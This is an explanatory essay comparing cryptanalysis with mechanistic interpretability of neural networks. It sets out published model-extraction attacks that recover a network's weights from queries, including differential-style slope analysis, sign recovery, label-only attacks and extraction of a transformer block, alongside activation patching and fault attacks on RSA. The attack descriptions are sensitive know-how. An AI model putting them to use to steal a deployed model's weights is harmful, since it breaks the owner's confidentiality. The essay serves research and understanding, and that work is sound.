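# What cryptanalysis offers the mechanistic interpretability of neural networks

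## Ciphers, neural networks and what an investigator can see

Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking ciphers, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Ciphers and neural networks are both functions that transform an input through a long series of simple steps, and the output reveals little about how it was produced. Cryptanalysis is much the older field and has fairly settled views on what an attack must achieve, and with what resources, before a cipher counts as broken. Mechanistic interpretability has nothing comparable yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. Can the methods of cryptanalysis, or its standards of evidence, help mechanistic interpretability?

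### Ciphers, keys and rounds

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into scrambled text, the ciphertext. The ciphertext also depends on a key, a secret value that the sender and receiver share. A block cipher encrypts the message in fixed-size blocks. For each key, it maps every possible input block to a different output block, so the receiver can reverse it.

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies the block cipher that is the usual choice today. Its blocks are 128 bits long and its keys 128, 192 or 256 bits. The computer lays a block out as a four-by-four grid of bytes, the state. It stretches the key into a series of round keys and combines the first of them with the state. Then it repeats a short routine, the round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key:

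1. A fixed substitution table, the S-box, replaces each byte with another.
2. The rows of the grid shift sideways by different amounts.
3. A fixed matrix multiplies each column and so mixes its four bytes. The last round skips this step.
4. The next round key goes in by exclusive-or, which flips a bit of the state wherever the round key has a 1.

Only the fourth step involves anything secret. The standard prints the table, the shifts and the matrix in full.

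A single round would hide little. Rutgers University's course guide to cryptography explains why the rounds are repeated, using two terms from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The S-boxes provide confusion, which makes the relation between key and ciphertext too complicated for a short equation to describe. Diffusion comes from the shifting and mixing, which spread the influence of each plaintext bit over many ciphertext bits. In a cipher with good diffusion, changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output.

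### Neurons, layers and attention

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 computes 2×3 − 1×2 − 1 = 3 for the inputs 3 and 2, and outputs 3. For the inputs 1 and 3, it computes 2×1 − 1×3 − 1 = −2 and outputs 0. A number like this inside the network, or a vector of them, is called an activation. Activations depend on the input, whereas the weights stay the same for all inputs.

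A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs of the next layer. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Training the same network again generally produces different weights.

Today's language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this kind with attention layers. For each position in a text, an attention head computes how relevant the other positions are. It then adds information from those positions, weighted by relevance, to the activations at the current position.

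### Where the structures match and where they part

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares neural networks to ciphers. It treats a cipher as a function with a key k and a network as a function with parameters θ (all its weights and biases), and likens the network's layers to a cipher's rounds. On this account, recovering θ from queries (inputs submitted to a system to observe its outputs) is much the same problem as recovering k.

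Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) compare the two in more detail in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* Ciphers and neural networks both alternate an affine step, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, with a nonlinear step, which is the S-box in a cipher and ReLU in a network. In AES the matrices are public and only the round keys are secret, whereas a company that guards its network keeps the matrices secret. Ito and colleagues point out that some cipher designs also use secret matrices.

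They also point out a difference between ciphers and ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Around almost any input x there is a small region in which f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fδ, where δ is a small change to the input and F is a matrix that depends only on the region. For the neuron above, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by exactly 0.2 near the inputs 3 and 2, but has no effect near 1 and 3. A cipher has no such regions, because the smallest possible change to its input is one bit, and ciphers are designed so that changing one bit scrambles the whole output. Local linearity is a large part of why investigators can recover some networks' weights from queries alone, but it is a property of ReLU and its close relatives. The original transformer used ReLU, but many later models, including Llama 3, use other functions, so a result about ReLU networks may not hold for them.

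Carlini and colleagues point out three more differences between ciphers and neural networks. A cryptanalyst can claim to have broken a cipher without learning any of the key, for instance by telling its outputs from random ones, while someone recovering a network is interested only in its parameters. Networks usually map a large input, such as an image, to a small output, so many inputs share an output, which never happens in a block cipher. Networks also compute with rounded real numbers, whereas a cipher's arithmetic is exact.

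These differences arise because designers build ciphers to withstand investigation, while developers build networks to be accurate. Carlini and colleagues conclude that it would be very surprising if networks resisted attacks that cryptographers took decades to learn to prevent. Their conclusion is about the secrecy of the weights, and it gives no reason to expect that the weights will be easy to understand once they are known.

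### Levels of access

An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. An investigator who can also choose the inputs can mount a chosen-input attack. For ciphers, this is usually called a chosen-plaintext attack, and any modern cipher has to resist it.

Designers once judged ciphers as if attackers would never have more than this. That changed in the late 1990s, according to *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019), when Kocher and colleagues pointed out that a device running a cipher can reveal information about a secret through physical effects of the computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. This is called side-channel leakage. An attacker who measures it has access somewhere between the two extremes, a setting cryptographers call a grey box.

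White-box access means seeing the whole computation. In 2002 Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot described an attacker who owns the device that runs the cipher, such as a phone that holds a bank's or a film distributor's key. This attacker can read the program, inspect its memory and change intermediate results as it runs. The usual defence hides the key in large look-up tables protected by layers of random encodings. By 2019, according to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, researchers had broken every published scheme of this kind for a standard cipher.

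NIST publishes its cipher because of a rule that *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces to an 1883 article on military cryptography by the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern form of the principle, security must rest on the key alone, and everything else counts as public. Users can quickly replace a stolen key, but a system that depends on a secret method is no longer secure once the method is known.

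Openness also matters because people can try to break a cipher only if they know exactly how it works. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher has no shortcut, and a designer's failure to find one means little, since anyone can invent a cipher that they cannot break themselves. According to Rutgers University's guide, confidence in a cipher comes from the failure of other people who wanted to break it and tried for a long time.

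Interpretability researchers usually have white-box access, either because they work for the developer or because the developer has released the weights. They can record and overwrite any activation. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface has only black-box access. The main difference between the fields is that the cryptanalyst knows the algorithm and is looking for a short key, while the interpretability researcher has every weight and is looking for an intelligible description of what the weights do.

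A cryptanalyst attacking AES with its shortest key has to find 128 unknown bits. Finding them by trial would take 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, but checking a candidate key takes almost no time, because the cryptanalyst can encrypt a few known plaintexts and compare the results with the known ciphertexts. Carlini and colleagues pair a network's weights with a cipher's key. On that pairing, the interpretability researcher starts with what the cryptanalyst is trying to find, but it is much less clear when the researcher has finished. A description of a network can be correct but incomplete, or correct on most inputs and wrong on the rest, and no single test settles whether it is good enough.

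In cryptography, the white-box attacker is probably the closest counterpart to the interpretability researcher, although Alpirez Bock and colleagues do not discuss neural networks. Both can see the whole system and still have to work out something about it. But the attacker is looking for a key of known length that plays a known part in a known algorithm and was hidden on purpose. Nobody hid anything in a trained network, but it can still be hard to read because ordinary training rewards accuracy and has no term for readability.

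### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if researchers study a model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and intervene on those internals to establish cause and effect. Researchers in the field aim to describe models mainly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the activations, often a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, that corresponds to a concept and influences related behaviour. A circuit is a part of the network that performs a particular computation.

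One of the best-known circuits, which Barez and colleagues use as an example, continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text runs A B C A B, and the model has to predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head passes information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. A second head, working at the later B, uses that information to find the position and copies C from it. This account is specific because it identifies the components, describes what each contributes, and predicts that removing either head will spoil the behaviour.

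Researchers have many tools for arriving at such accounts, two of which can be compared with cryptanalysis. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Probing trains a small model, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations.

The description an investigator ends up with may look nothing like what a person would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

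### The rival comparison: compiled software

Interpretability researchers more often compare their work to reverse engineering software than to cryptanalysis. A programmer writes source code with named variables and comments, a compiler turns it into a binary file of bare machine instructions, and a reverse engineer tries to work out from the binary what the program does. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) sets out the correspondences in the first two columns of the table below. The third column extends them to ciphers. Its pairing of key and parameters follows Carlini and colleagues, and its other entries are an extrapolation.

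| Ordinary program | Neural network | Block cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Cryptanalysis |
| Program binary | Parameters | Key |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture | Published algorithm |
| Program state, memory | Activations | State |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Byte of the state |

Olah's argument depends on the last row. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. The same is true of a weight, which only determines how one activation affects another. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one represents, and Olah holds that dividing activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task of interpretability. The cipher column has no equivalent task, because the specification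 defines every byte of the state.

Neural networks are hard to divide into meaningful units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, and whole layers seem too coarse. The word "feature" is also hard to define. Olah wants a definition that includes a car detector but excludes a detector of cars and cats, and proposes several without choosing one.

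Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's notes on their call, shows that much of reverse engineering has a counterpart in interpretability. Reverse engineers distinguish static analysis, in which they read the binary, from dynamic analysis, in which they watch it run. Nanda matches these to studying the weights and studying the model on various inputs. Reverse engineers also start from inputs and outputs, form hypotheses, and look for inputs that would distinguish between them, a method familiar to cryptanalysts.

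The notes record one "big disanalogy", which is that software represents its input in a standard way that is easy to find, whereas in a network finding the representations is most of the work. In a program that handles images, for example, a block of code that does a great deal of floating-point multiplication is very likely decompressing the image, because such multiplication is rare elsewhere in these programs. Nanda was also surprised to learn that reverse engineers seldom try to recover a whole program and instead look only for the part that matters to them. Yona's advice to think as the programmer would have thought points to another disanalogy, since a trained network had no programmer whose habits or intentions an investigator could guess.

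The software comparison describes what interpretability is looking for better than the cipher comparison does. The cipher comparison is more help in deciding whether anyone has found it, because a cryptanalyst who proposes a plausible key has to show that it decrypts. Reverse engineers of Yona's kind work from educated guesses and regard full rigour as a waste of time. This works for them because they can eventually check whether the suspected vulnerability is in the program. Claims about networks seldom face such a clear test, and Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility.

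## Recovering a network's weights from small input differences

Model extraction means recovering a network's weights from queries alone. A claim to have done this is almost as easy to check as a proposed key, because researchers can run their copy next to the original and compare the outputs. Cryptographers have done much of the work on model extraction since 2020. Their main idea comes from differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir set out in a 1991 article.

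### Differences in ciphers

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts many pairs of plaintexts. The two plaintexts in every pair differ in the same way, for example in the same three bits. The attacker then looks for differences between the paired ciphertexts that occur more often than they would by chance.

The key makes each ciphertext unpredictable, but it does much less to hide the difference between two of them. Each round of AES, for example, combines the state with a round key k by exclusive-or, written ⊕. Two states x and x′ become x ⊕ k and x′ ⊕ k, and their difference is

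(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′

so the key drops out. Shifting the rows and mixing the columns alters the difference in a way that anyone can calculate without the key. Only the S-box creates uncertainty, because there the output difference depends on the two values themselves as well as on how they differ. Even so, some output differences are likelier than others.

Suppose that each round of a weak cipher turns one particular difference into another, predictable one a quarter of the time. If the rounds behave independently, the predictions for five rounds all hold for (1/4)⁵ of the pairs, or about one in a thousand. With 32-bit blocks, a random cipher would produce the final difference in only about one in four billion pairs, so a few thousand pairs are enough to notice the excess. To find the key, the attacker predicts the difference one round before the end, guesses part of the last round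 key, and uses the guess to undo the last round for every pair. The attacker can recognize the right guess because it makes the predicted difference appear as often as expected, which wrong guesses usually don't.

Designers of modern ciphers plan for this attack. In the AES S-box, any nonzero input difference leads to a given output difference for at most 4 of the 256 possible byte values.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

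Carlini and colleagues call their method for ReLU networks a differential attack and name differential cryptanalysis as its most prominent inspiration. They do not match the two step by step, but the algebra starts in the same way. A network with no hidden layer computes f(x) = Ax + b, and for a small change δ to the input

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Aδ

The bias b cancels in the difference, as the round key does in a cipher. If δ changes only one input, we can find that input's weight from the difference.

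A hidden layer makes this harder because each neuron is on for some inputs and outputs zero for others. At a typical input, small changes reveal only the combined effect of all the neurons that are on. But the attacker can isolate a neuron at an input where it alone is about to switch on or off, which Carlini and colleagues call a critical point. The function's slope changes abruptly there. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so subtracting one slope from the other leaves only the switching neuron's contribution.

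A function with one input and one neuron is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = x + 3·max(0, 2x − 1)

Below x = 0.5 the neuron outputs zero and the slope is 1. Above it the slope is 1 + 3×2 = 7. An investigator who can only submit queries might find that f(0.4) = 0.4, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.6) = 1.2, and calculate

(f(0.6) + f(0.4) − 2·f(0.5)) / 0.1 = 6

The same calculation gives zero when all three points lie on the same side of the kink. Because the kink is at x = 0.5, the neuron's bias is −0.5 times its incoming weight. The 6 is the product of the incoming weight, 2, and the outgoing weight, 3. No query can separate these factors, because 3·max(0, 2x − 1), 6·max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 6x − 3) give the same outputs for every x. Carlini and colleagues accept any of the three as correct.

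When a neuron has several inputs, the attacker also learns the ratios between its incoming weights. For 3·max(0, 2x + 5y − 1), the slope changes by 6 in the x direction and 15 in the y direction, so the two incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to 5. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the attacker can recover all the incoming weights in the same way, up to a single unknown factor.

The full attack recovers the network one layer at a time:

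1. The attacker picks random lines through the space of inputs and searches along them for places where the slope changes.
2. At each critical point, the attacker measures the change of slope in many directions and solves for a list of weights, on the assumption that the neuron is in the first layer.
3. Many of the neurons are really in deeper layers, and for those the assumption produces lists that look random. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron produce the same list, apart from the unknown factor. The attacker keeps the lists that recur.
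4. The attacker works out whether each unknown factor is positive or negative.
5. With the first layer known, the attacker can calculate what it passes on, and treats the second layer as the new first layer.

Deeper layers take more work because the attacker can't set their inputs freely. About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given input, and the attacker can't learn the weights from those neurons at a critical point where they are off. The attacker therefore has to combine several critical points to recover each neuron's list of weights.

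Carlini and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output at full 64-bit precision. Under these conditions, they recovered a network that recognises handwritten digits and has one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about three million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁸) on any input. The largest network they recovered with two hidden layers had about 4,000 parameters, and the largest with three had 1,110.

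Carlini and colleagues suggest that a network may be more like a message authentication code, a keyed function that condenses a message into a short tag, than a block cipher, because its output is small. Rounding causes the most trouble in practice of the differences they list from ordinary cryptanalysis. The attacker measures slopes by subtracting nearly equal numbers, which loses precision. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third layer unrecoverable. They therefore needed an extra step to refine each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

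### The sign problem

Step 4 was the bottleneck. In the toy function, 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) would also change the slope by 6 at x = 0.5. The only difference is that this neuron is on below the kink and off above it. If the neuron were the whole function, the flat side would show which version was correct, but other parts of a network obscure which side is flat. In the toy function, replacing the separate x term with 7x − 3 can remove the difference completely, because 7x − 3 + 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) equals f(x) everywhere. An ordinary fully connected network has no such direct path from input to output, so a neuron with the wrong sign generally gives the wrong function and spoils the recovery of every later layer.

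In networks whose layers get narrower, Carlini and colleagues could find a neuron's sign by choosing inputs that pushed only that neuron's value up or down and seeing which change affected the output. Most networks of practical interest get wider somewhere, and for those the attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 2²⁵⁶ for 256 neurons.

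*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduces the neuron wiggle, a method for determining the signs one at a time. The attacker starts at a critical point of the neuron, chooses a small input change that moves this neuron's value much more than the other neurons' values, and applies it in both directions. The ReLU passes the neuron's movement on to the output only on the side where the neuron is on, so the larger change in output usually marks that side. Because the other neurons also move a little, the wrong side sometimes shows the larger change, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues combined the evidence from 200 unrelated inputs for each neuron.

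They tested this on a network that sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They used the neuron wiggle for most layers and two other methods for the rest, and found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The older approach would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ combinations in each layer. The demonstration covered only the signs. Foerster and colleagues later joined the two halves of the attack and found that most of the time now went on recovering the weights up to sign, rather than on finding the signs.

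### Less information for the attacker

The early attacks depended on generous assumptions, several of which researchers have since removed. A public classifier may return only a label such as "dog" or "cat", and in 2020 Carlini and colleagues listed this restriction among the defences that would easily defeat their attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, which Carlini published in 2025 with other co-authors, describes an attack that needs only labels, although others dispute how the resources it requires grow with the size of the network.

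An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes, but can find inputs where the label changes. These inputs form a boundary between two classes. Two of the network's outputs are equal along the boundary, so it is flat wherever the network is linear and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can use the directions of the boundary on either side of a bend in place of the slopes.

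Signs were again the difficult part. The 2025 method started from a bend and walked along the boundary in both directions to see which way led sooner to a bend caused by a later layer. Its inventors tested this on trained networks only with white-box access. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaced the walk with a statistical comparison of angles at bends the attacker has already found. With 50 bends per neuron, this method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly in layers 2 to 5 of a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

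They then carried out the whole attack using only labels, on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Their copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes, so the figure is a better measure of how well the attack recovered the function as a whole than of how the copies would do in ordinary use.

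Attacks are starting to work on larger networks because the calculations have become faster. An attacker must sort the bends by neuron before using them. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time for sorting 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Using only output labels, they recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, with about two billion queries in under 13 hours. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, they still used white-box access to find the bends.

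The attacker may not need to know the architecture either. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width, run part of the attack and look for signs that the guess was wrong. If a layer has 10 neurons and the attacker guesses 12, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, because the two extra neurons do not exist. Their method needs the network's raw outputs, and they demonstrated it on fully connected ReLU networks.

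### Activations without kinks

Language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no critical points. Carlini and colleagues regarded ReLU as the only assumption essential to their attack, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues also excluded smooth functions. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) have since concluded in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that smoothness offers no effective protection. Nanyang Technological University's 2025 announcement of a talk on this work, under the same title, explains that the attack relies on activation functions that become almost linear outside a narrow range. One such function is SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It turns 10 into 9.9995 and −10 into −0.0005, close to the 10 and 0 that ReLU gives.

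Many current language models also use gated layers, in which each unit multiplies two quantities together. A simple gated unit with one input computes SiLU(gx)·ux, where g and u are weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recover the weights of such units by submitting each input x and its negative, −x. The sum of the two responses is gx·ux, which changes sign if g does. Their difference is gx·tanh(gx/2)·ux, which stays the same if g changes sign. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the size of g without knowing its sign, and the sums to find the sign.

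Shi and Fu tested the method on layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of language models with public weights. On six Qwen layers, calculated at high precision and with 128 of the output coordinates, the median error of the recovered function was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. When the layers ran at the lower precisions common in practice, the median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and they did not recover every stored weight exactly in any case.

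These weights came from real language models, but Shi and Fu fed vectors directly into a single layer and read its output. A user of a complete model cannot do this, because earlier layers determine the layer's input and later ones transform its output. Shi and Fu write that getting an inner layer's responses from the final outputs "remains unsolved".

### A complete transformer block

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) presents the attack that covers the most parts of a transformer at once, under fairly realistic arithmetic. It recovers a whole block, which is an attention layer followed by a layer of neurons. As in current language models, the block rescales the vectors that enter each layer and adds each layer's input back to its output. The attacker sees only the final vector at the last position.

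The difficulty is that the attention layer and the neurons affect each other's contribution to the output, and at the start the attacker knows neither. Zheng and colleagues choose inputs that simplify one part at a time:

- If the last position holds a vector of zeros, all positions become equally relevant and every attention head just averages them. This reveals the combined effect of the heads.
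- If the input has only one position, attention has nothing to choose between and its effect is already known. The attacker can then work out the neurons' weights.
- For other inputs, the attacker chooses the last vector so that a certain change elsewhere in the input affects the relevance scores of one head and not those of the rest. Subtracting two responses cancels the other heads.

A last step adjusts all the recovered parameters together until the copy's outputs fit the observed ones as closely as possible.

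All 72 attempts succeeded, on blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters. For the largest blocks, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. This sounds like very few, but each response was a vector of 256 numbers. In the cheapest case the attacker saw about 65 numbers for every parameter, while Carlini and colleagues had needed about 30 for their digit network in 2020. The accuracy depended mainly on the format in which the block stored and calculated its numbers:

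| Number format | Bits per number | Largest relative error of the copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 32 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.11% |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.82% |

All the blocks were untrained, with random weights. They also had no positional encoding, which tracks word order in a language model, and the attacker could submit any vectors up to a certain length. Zheng and colleagues list trained models, positional encodings and several blocks in a row as future work. Lin and colleagues had already published an attack on small synthetic transformers with several layers in November 2026, but according to Zheng and colleagues, it needs the output vectors at every position and 128-bit arithmetic.

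Weight recovery is still far from working on a deployed language model, which has dozens of blocks and usually billions of parameters, takes words rather than arbitrary vectors, and returns only text or at most some probabilities through its public interface. The closest attempt is probably *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, an earlier attack by Carlini with another group. According to Shi and Fu, it recovered a language model's last weight matrix through the public interface, up to a change of coordinates. That matrix turns the model's final activations into scores for possible next words, but it doesn't include the weights of the attention heads and neurons that produce those activations.

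### What interpretability gains

Most interpretability researchers already have the weights that these attacks recover, and extracting them would not explain a model anyway. Carlini and colleagues state that their results do not depend on how the function was chosen or whether it is useful. The same method therefore works on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to explain.

Testing a network from outside can reveal its weights, although people sometimes argue that such testing can never show how a network works inside. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that complete knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoid activations, an older smooth type, determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the neurons. The recent attacks show that for some networks a few million well-chosen queries are enough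 in practice.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, point out that such work also helps to show which components of a transformer can be identified from its inputs and outputs. For example, an attention head calculates relevance with two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can determine either matrix on its own, just as none could separate the 2 and the 3 in the toy function. A researcher who claims that one of these matrices has a particular role needs to explain what that means, since a different pair with the same product would behave identically.

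How much a network's behaviour reveals also depends on who chooses the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that it can be extremely hard (NP-complete) even to decide whether any three-neuron network fits a fixed collection of inputs and outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues contrast this with their own setting, where the attacker chooses the inputs and is unlikely to run into this difficulty. Interpretability researchers often study a model on a fixed collection of texts, so their behavioural evidence is closer to what Blum and Rivest considered, although they can also look at the weights.

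Even with chosen inputs, a copy can match the original network's outputs closely but its weights less closely. In one of the small BF16 blocks that Zheng and colleagues tested, the copy's output was within about 0.5% of the original's, but the weights of the worst-recovered neuron were off by 9%. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also warn that their attack can miss neurons that almost never switch on or off. Leaving out such a neuron barely changes the outputs, so it hardly matters to someone who wants a working copy, but it could matter a great deal to someone looking for behaviour that a rare input triggers. An interpretability researcher who relied on matching outputs could miss such neurons too, and the weights are the obvious place to look for them.

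Interpretability researchers might also borrow the attackers' way of choosing inputs that isolate one neuron. Because researchers have the weights, they can find a critical point of a particular neuron much more easily than an attacker can. They could then compare two nearly identical inputs on either side of it, knowing that the change in slope between them comes from that neuron alone. Overwriting the neuron's activation would also isolate it, but might put the network into a state that no input can produce. Chosen inputs avoid this problem because the network computes every activation from them.

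None of the extraction papers tests whether this would help anyone understand a language model, and there are reasons to doubt it. The inputs that isolate a neuron are arbitrary lists of numbers, which may not correspond to any text, and text can't be changed by the tiny amounts these attacks use. A critical point is also where a neuron only starts to contribute, so it reveals little about the neuron's role when strongly active. And since single neurons are often not meaningful units, even an isolated neuron may be the wrong thing to study.

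## Activation patching compared with input differences and injected faults

In an extraction attack, the attacker learns about the inside of a network by choosing its inputs. Researchers who have the weights can intervene more directly with activation patching, a standard way to find which parts of a language model matter for a particular behaviour.

### How patching works

Researchers start with two prompts that differ in one respect. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". We can call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) set it out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs:

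1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of the patch is the change in output between the second run and the third. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and researchers usually measure the logit difference (LD), here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They scale it so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour:

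effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component of interest and look for large effects.

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two directions denoising and noising, but this section uses the plainer names restoring and damaging. Restoring tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while damaging tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give very different answers, although people often treat them as mirror images.

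The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the ones that process the language. A component that does the same thing for both prompts won't show up, however important it is.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper's circuit is therefore a historical example, but researchers still test new patching methods on it.

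GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups do the main work:

- Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
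- Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the logits. They first identified the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only in the input to particular later components.

Two tests supported their account. When they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, 87% of the logit difference remained. They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, did not increase errors.

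But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute something else or very little, compensated. They called these heads backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. They then searched for hard cases and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the intact model well but becomes less accurate when heads are removed.

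### From input differences to injected faults

The clean and corrupted prompts differ in a chosen way, like the input pairs in differential cryptanalysis. But a cryptanalyst chooses the difference most likely to survive many rounds, while an interpretability researcher chooses a meaningful one, such as which name is repeated.

Activation patching adds a third run, in which part of the internal state comes from one input and the rest from the other. Changing the input can't produce this mixed state, because every later value is then computed from the new input. An attacker who can only choose plaintexts has to predict how a difference will travel through the cipher's rounds, while a researcher who patches a network can put the difference where they want it.

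Patching more closely resembles fault analysis, in which the attacker disturbs a device while it is encrypting or signing. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton introduced the idea in 1996. Their paper *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* shows that a single erroneous signature can break one common way of computing RSA signatures.

The secret in RSA is a pair of large prime numbers whose product is public. To save time, many devices compute a signature separately for each prime and then combine the two results. For example, if the primes are 3 and 5, the public product is 15. A correct signature of 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. If an error changes only the second remainder to 4, the device outputs 4, the number below 15 with remainders 1 and 4. The difference between the two signatures is 7 − 4 = 3, which is one of the secret primes.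 With real keys the difference is a huge multiple of one prime, but a computer can quickly find the factor it shares with the public product.

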